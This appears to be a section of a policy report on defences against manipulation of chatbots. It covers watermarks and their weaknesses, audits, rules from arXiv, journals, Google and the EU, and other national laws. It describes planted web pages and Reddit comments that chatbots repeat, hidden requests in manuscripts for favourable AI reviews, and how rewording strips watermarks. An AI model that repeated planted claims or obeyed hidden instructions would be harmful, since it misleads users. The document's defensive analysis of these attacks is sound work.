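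If a national archive digitally signs a scan of a treaty, a reader can confirm that the scan came from the archive and that nobody has altered it. The signature does not prove that the treaty is authentic, since the archive may have scanned a forgery. A propaganda outlet can also put valid signatures on its articles. A missing signature proves little, because most files have never had one and a screenshot usually removes it. A signature on an article does not cover a chatbot's paraphrase of it.

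Watermarks identify text that a particular company's model generated. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes how the software picks each piece of text. In a simplified version, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give every possible next piece a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. Ordinary text has an average score of about 0.5. If the two candidates always differ, watermarked text averages 0.75, because there is a three in four chance that at least one of them scores 1. Someone with the key can compute a text's average and see which figure it is closer to. The real system uses many scores and several rounds of comparison.

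The watermark is weakest in short factual answers. When the model is almost certain of the next word, both candidates are usually the same, so there is nothing to choose between. If they differ only a fifth of the time, the average falls to 0.55. In the simplified version, a detector would need about 100 pieces to identify text whose candidates always differ, but about 2,500 to be equally sure about text whose candidates differ a fifth of the time. Translating or thoroughly rewording the text can also remove the watermark.

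A watermark, like a signature, does not show whether a text is true. It would mark an accurate summary of the Battle of Waterloo and a denialist speech in the same way, and a hoax written by a person or by another company's model would not carry it. It could still help developers keep their own models' output out of new training data, and help investigators trace a batch of fake articles to the service that generated them.

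### Independent audits

Any of these defences can stop working when attackers adapt or a company changes its model, so outsiders need to test chatbots repeatedly. Greene and Shapiro designed their software so that researchers can repeat an audit with new questions as the stories change. With the research group Doublethink Lab, they have begun using it to measure how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives about Taiwan's election. They argue that businesses and other organisations should pay for such tools so that journalists and civil society groups can run their own audits.

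An audit needs a large sample of answers to detect a small change in how often a model repeats a false claim. If 5% of answers repeat the claim, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.4 points with 10,000. Both margins assume that the answers are independent, and an auditor who asked one question 10,000 times would learn little about the model's answers on other subjects.

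To count a chatbot's false answers, researchers only need to be able to send it thousands of questions in several languages and save the replies. They should test the product that the public uses, because the version a company offers to programmers may have different instructions or search different pages. They also need to know which version of the model answered, or they could mistake the effect of an update for that of a propaganda campaign.

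Finding the cause of a false answer takes more access. An auditor would need to see every page the chatbot retrieved, including those it did not cite, and any saved memories or hidden instructions in the context. If none of these contained the claim, the auditor would next look in the training data, which most companies do not let outsiders search.

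## Rules of publishers, platforms and governments

An audit can show that a chatbot repeats a falsehood, but it does not oblige anyone to act. During 2026, archives, journals, Google and the European Union introduced or tightened rules that do. Most of these rules concern how people produce and publish text, because an editor or official can check that more easily than whether the text is true.

### arXiv's penalties

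In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media reported that his examples were references to papers that do not exist and remarks the model addressed to the author, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them.

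Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. Only some of them must then have their papers peer-reviewed first, typically just three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through detection software and reader complaints. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be named on the paper.

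In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban widely, because thousands of manuscripts a year might qualify and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punished only a few authors, the others would have little reason to change. If it bans 5% of offenders for a year, the expected loss is 18 days of access per offence (0.05 × 365), which easily justifies spending a few hours checking references. If it bans one in 1,000, the expected loss is about nine hours.

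Anna Abalkina, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. It may deter their customers, who are real researchers with careers to protect. But banning an invented author, such as one of the six on the copy of Elle O'Brien's preprint, penalizes no real person. arXiv's endorsement rule may do more against invented authors. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. Before that, an academic email address was enough.

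Authors can use AI without inventing references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code. However, some of the papers did not support the claims they were cited for, and arXiv's ban will rarely catch such citations.

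arXiv also has to deal with the number of papers. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). On 1 October it announced a limit of two new submissions per author per month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Dietterich explained that a relatively small group of authors was taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time with low-quality papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October. That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily number hardly changed. One month is too short to judge the limit, which in any case affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers.

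### Disclosure, screening and retraction at journals

Medical journals rely heavily on disclosure. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), recommends that journals require authors to describe any use of AI when they submit a paper. Editors may treat failure to do so as misconduct.

The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, adopted stricter rules in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors may not use AI to generate or even format references, or to draft opinion articles and letters to the editor. They may use it to search the literature, translate or prepare a manuscript if they disclose the software, the dates and the purpose. They do not have to disclose grammar checks. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026)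 adds that authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. The ban on AI references will mostly catch nonexistent ones, because an editor usually cannot tell whether a genuine reference came from a chatbot.

Few authors disclose using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of submissions to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using it, probably fewer than had done so. At the JAMA Network, 68% of the disclosures were for correcting or refining language. RheumNow attributes some of the non-disclosure to fear that editors will be biased against AI-assisted work. Disclosure mainly helps editors know where to look for problems. It does little by itself to prevent fabricated references, since an author can declare using ChatGPT and still not check its output.

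ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars reviewers and editors from uploading a manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it. The rule is meant to protect authors' privacy, but it also protects journals from authors who hide requests to AI systems for a favourable review in the text. It does not prevent this manipulation when a reviewer ignores the rule or a journal runs its own chatbot on manuscripts.

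Some publishers screen references with software. Springer Nature announced in *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025) that it would check how relevant each reference is to the manuscript and have staff examine papers with several irrelevant ones. This should help find references that authors added to raise somebody's citation count. It is less suited to finding references that a chatbot invented, which tend to fit the subject closely, as the 18 false references in the bladder surgery article did. To find those, a publisher has to look up each title, as the large audits did.

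The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, revised its guidelines for published articles in 2025. ALPSP, an association of non-profit publishers, reports that the grounds for retraction now include a publication process compromised by paper mills or citation manipulation. Carelessly pasting in two invented references is not manipulation, so editors may still have to decide whether a correction is enough. COPE urges journals to act promptly but, as Library Learning Space notes, it did not set a deadline.

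COPE's guidelines recommend an expression of concern, a public notice that an article may be unreliable, if an investigation will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Such a notice could have warned readers about the *Cureus* article on bixonimania, but only after somebody had told the editors about the problem, and the long delay came before that. A chatbot would also have to find the notice along with the article.

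### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026 Google extended its definition of search spam to include attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the definition had not previously mentioned AI and now covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search. Google finds violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and can rank violating sites lower or remove them from the results.

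Google's policy could work well against sites that copy. Its examples of abuse include republishing other sites' content without adding anything, and running several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The Pravda network does both, so Google could remove the network's pages without deciding whether any story is true. The Chinese network of promotional accounts might also violate the policy, since Google prohibits publishing many pages that offer little to users and are meant mainly to influence rankings.

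The policy is harder to apply to a single original page. Germain's article about hot dogs used no hidden text, copied nothing and was not part of a large set. It fell under the general definition because it deceived users, but Google would have had to know that the championship never took place to recognise that. The policy also treats forums and press release services as legitimate places for outside content, although it prohibits some abuses on them. A planted Reddit comment or a state broadcaster's press release may therefore not violate the policy.

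Google's policy describes the penalties but gives no figures on how often the company applies them to manipulation of AI answers, so outsiders cannot easily judge its effect. The policy also does not bind other companies. In a better-documented response, Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches in January 2026 after The Guardian reported that they gave inaccurate health information. This kind of response is quick, but it depends on a journalist finding the error.

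### The EU's labelling duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI companies and the organisations that use their systems. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. According to Sidley, another law firm, a political agreement gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

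Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that a machine produced it. Usercentrics explains that the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text before publication and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities share enforcement and may interpret the duties differently. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, finished in June 2026, to help demonstrate compliance.

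These duties mainly address misuse, in which a person uses a model to write false text for others to read. They have little effect when a chatbot repeats a planted page. The page needs no label if a person wrote it. The chatbot's answer could carry every required mark and still be false, and the user already knows that a chatbot wrote it.

The exemption for reviewed text makes sense for a newspaper whose reporters use AI to prepare drafts, but it is easy to claim because an official would have to show that nobody had properly reviewed the text. The requirement of editorial responsibility may be more useful. If a model wrote the Hanover Institute's 124 reports in nine days, the institute would struggle to show who was responsible for them, because its site names no authors or staff.

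### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT, which had declared 159.1 million users there, according to PPC Land. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' questions, partly by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that no chatbot had come under the Act before.

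OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, which under the Act include harm to elections and public debate. The Commission supervises compliance with Ireland's media regulator and can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

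This duty covers manipulation through search, which the AI Act's labels do not. OpenAI has to show that it has looked for the risk and taken reasonable steps against it, but it can choose among the available defences, and the duty does not make every false answer illegal. The Digital Services Act also requires large services to pay for independent audits and to give approved researchers access to data on systemic risks. If that access comes to include the pages ChatGPT retrieved for an answer, auditors will be able to trace many false answers to their source.

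Reddit was designated on the same day and must now assess its own risks too. In the experiments on planted comments, deep-research agents often retrieved Reddit threads. A planted comment can therefore be a concern for both the company that hosts it and the one whose chatbot repeats it.

### Chatbots and sanctioned outlets

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, and has since added other Russian outlets. National authorities enforce the ban, which covers anyone who broadcasts the outlets' content or helps to distribute it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that chatbots still cite such content.

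The EU wrote its ban on RT with television, internet providers and video platforms in mind, so how it applies to chatbots is uncertain. A chatbot that reproduces several paragraphs of an RT article seems to be distributing it, while mentioning RT's claim to refute it is closer to journalism. A short paraphrase with a link falls between the two. If a model learned RT's wording in training, it may be impossible to show that an answer came from RT.

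Blocking the outlets' websites would stop direct citations, but not citations of copies elsewhere. It would also hide the original from a user who wants to know what RT claimed.

### The United States, China and other countries

Other governments have rules that affect some of the same practices, although they wrote several of them for different purposes.

| Rule | Start | What it requires | Enforcement | What it affects |
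|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | 1938 | People who do political work for foreign governments must register and label what they distribute | Justice Department | State-funded pages |
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | October 2024 | A business may not pass off a site it controls as an independent reviewer of products like its own | Federal Trade Commission | Sellers' planted pages |
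| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026, after a delay | Large AI services must mark images, video and audio, but not text | Civil penalties of $5,000 per violation | AI-generated media |
| UK Online Safety Act, false communications offence | January 2024 | People may not knowingly send false messages in order to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm | Criminal courts | Deliberate falsehoods |
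| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services must label text and media, visibly and in the file's data, and platforms must check for the labels | Internet regulator and other agencies | AI-generated pages |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | AI services must tell users that output is AI-generated | Fines, after a grace period | AI-generated text and media |

The oldest of these laws, which requires foreign governments' agents to register in the United States, has produced some of the best evidence about LLM grooming. Filings made under it linked the Hanover Institute to Israeli government advertising, and nobody had to judge whether the institute's reports were accurate. But the law works only if a contractor registers or prosecutors can reach that contractor. Neither is likely for TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that administers the Pravda network.

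The rule on reviews also targets hidden interests. It applies to a seller who invents a news outlet and publishes a ranking under its name that puts the seller's own product first. It would not apply to a company that openly ranks its product first on its own website, even if a chatbot repeats the ranking without naming the company.

### Adding reliable information

In a 2026 report that sets out seven areas for government action, Demos and the Turing Institute's CETaS call on governments to prepare for crises by strengthening the supply of information. One of their proposals is to support reliable information on subjects where little exists. Unlike most of the rules above, this addresses data voids directly.

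The invented Treaty of Karlsholm shows how the two approaches differ. A search returned three planted pages and two genuine ones that did not mention the treaty. If a moderator removes one planted page, still no page contradicts the other two. Suppose instead that Denmark's national archive publishes a page stating that no such treaty existed. In a simple vote, the false answer still wins by three to one. But with the source weights described earlier, the archive's page would have a weight of 2.6 if its reliability score were 0.9 (4 × 0.9 − 1), while three planted pages with scores of 0.3 each would have a combined weight of 0.6, so the correct answer would win.

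Adding information also takes nothing away from readers, and it continues to work when someone republishes a deleted page. But attackers choose the subject, and no archive can refute every treaty that somebody might invent, so public money does the most good where officials can predict what information will be missing. For instance, models did much worse on American voting rules in Spanish than in English, and an electoral authority can easily publish those rules in Spanish before an election. A central bank could likewise publish the rules on deposit insurance before rumours start a bank run.

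Chatbots cannot reach some reliable information because many newspapers block AI companies' software. If AI companies paid for access, newspapers might open their articles, and the money would help fund the reporting. Such payments would probably favour large newspapers and do little for places with no local reporters.

Removal may still be necessary for fast-spreading or dangerous falsehoods. A false dose for a medicine, for example, can hurt someone before a search engine indexes the page with the correct one.

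### Censorship, paternalism and the burden of labels

Governments that treat knowledge as a security matter may use this to justify suppressing inconvenient facts. China's labelling measures resemble Europe's, but since 2023 the country has also required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A developer could therefore get into trouble if its chatbot accurately described China as an autocracy.

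Epistemic security focuses on processes rather than individual statements, which offers some protection against censorship. Requiring a contractor to name its client, for example, leaves the contractor's claims online. The EU's ban on RT goes further because it suppresses accurate reports along with false ones. RT's French channel challenged the ban, and in July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld it as a proportionate and temporary limit on free expression. The ban is still in force more than four years later, which makes it harder to call temporary.

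Deciding for adults what they may read can be paternalistic, even when well meant. But readers cannot judge for themselves when somebody has hidden the source from them. These are both reasons to tell people who is behind a source rather than block it. In the Latvian study, assistants rarely labelled state-affiliated outlets as such, although a few words next to each link would have been enough. Such labels would help both voters who want to avoid Russian state media and those who want to know its position.

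Governments are also among the main sources of skewed information. Soviet officials concealed the Kyshtym explosion, Chinese state media have measurably influenced language models, and the Israeli contracts show that democracies skew information too. A state that pays for articles to fill a data void superficially resembles the Hanover Institute. It differs if the publisher names its funder from the start and editors can reach conclusions the funder dislikes. Governments can protect this disclosure and editorial independence by letting independent bodies, such as universities and public broadcasters, choose subjects and authors, and by applying disclosure rules to their own campaigns. Critics have a stronger case against the DSA, because the Commission, a political body, judges whether companies have done enough about risks to public debate. Companies can challenge its decisions in court,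 but a cautious company may remove lawful material to avoid the dispute.

A more practical problem with labels is that only honest people apply them. A researcher who discloses AI help may make reviewers suspicious, while one who doesn't usually faces no consequences. Readers may also come to assume that unlabelled text was written by a human, which would make a propagandist's unlabelled page more convincing. Exemptions for grammar checks and reviewed text reduce the burden on honest users but also give dishonest users an excuse not to disclose.

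A disclosure rule can still be useful against people who break it. An editor who finds invented references may be unable to prove that the author meant to deceive, but can often prove that the author used AI without declaring it. This gives the editor grounds to act. Similarly, American prosecutors can bring a case over a missing registration without having to argue in court about whether the propaganda was true. But the rule helps only after someone has found the offence, and a propagandist beyond the reach of any editor or court can ignore it.
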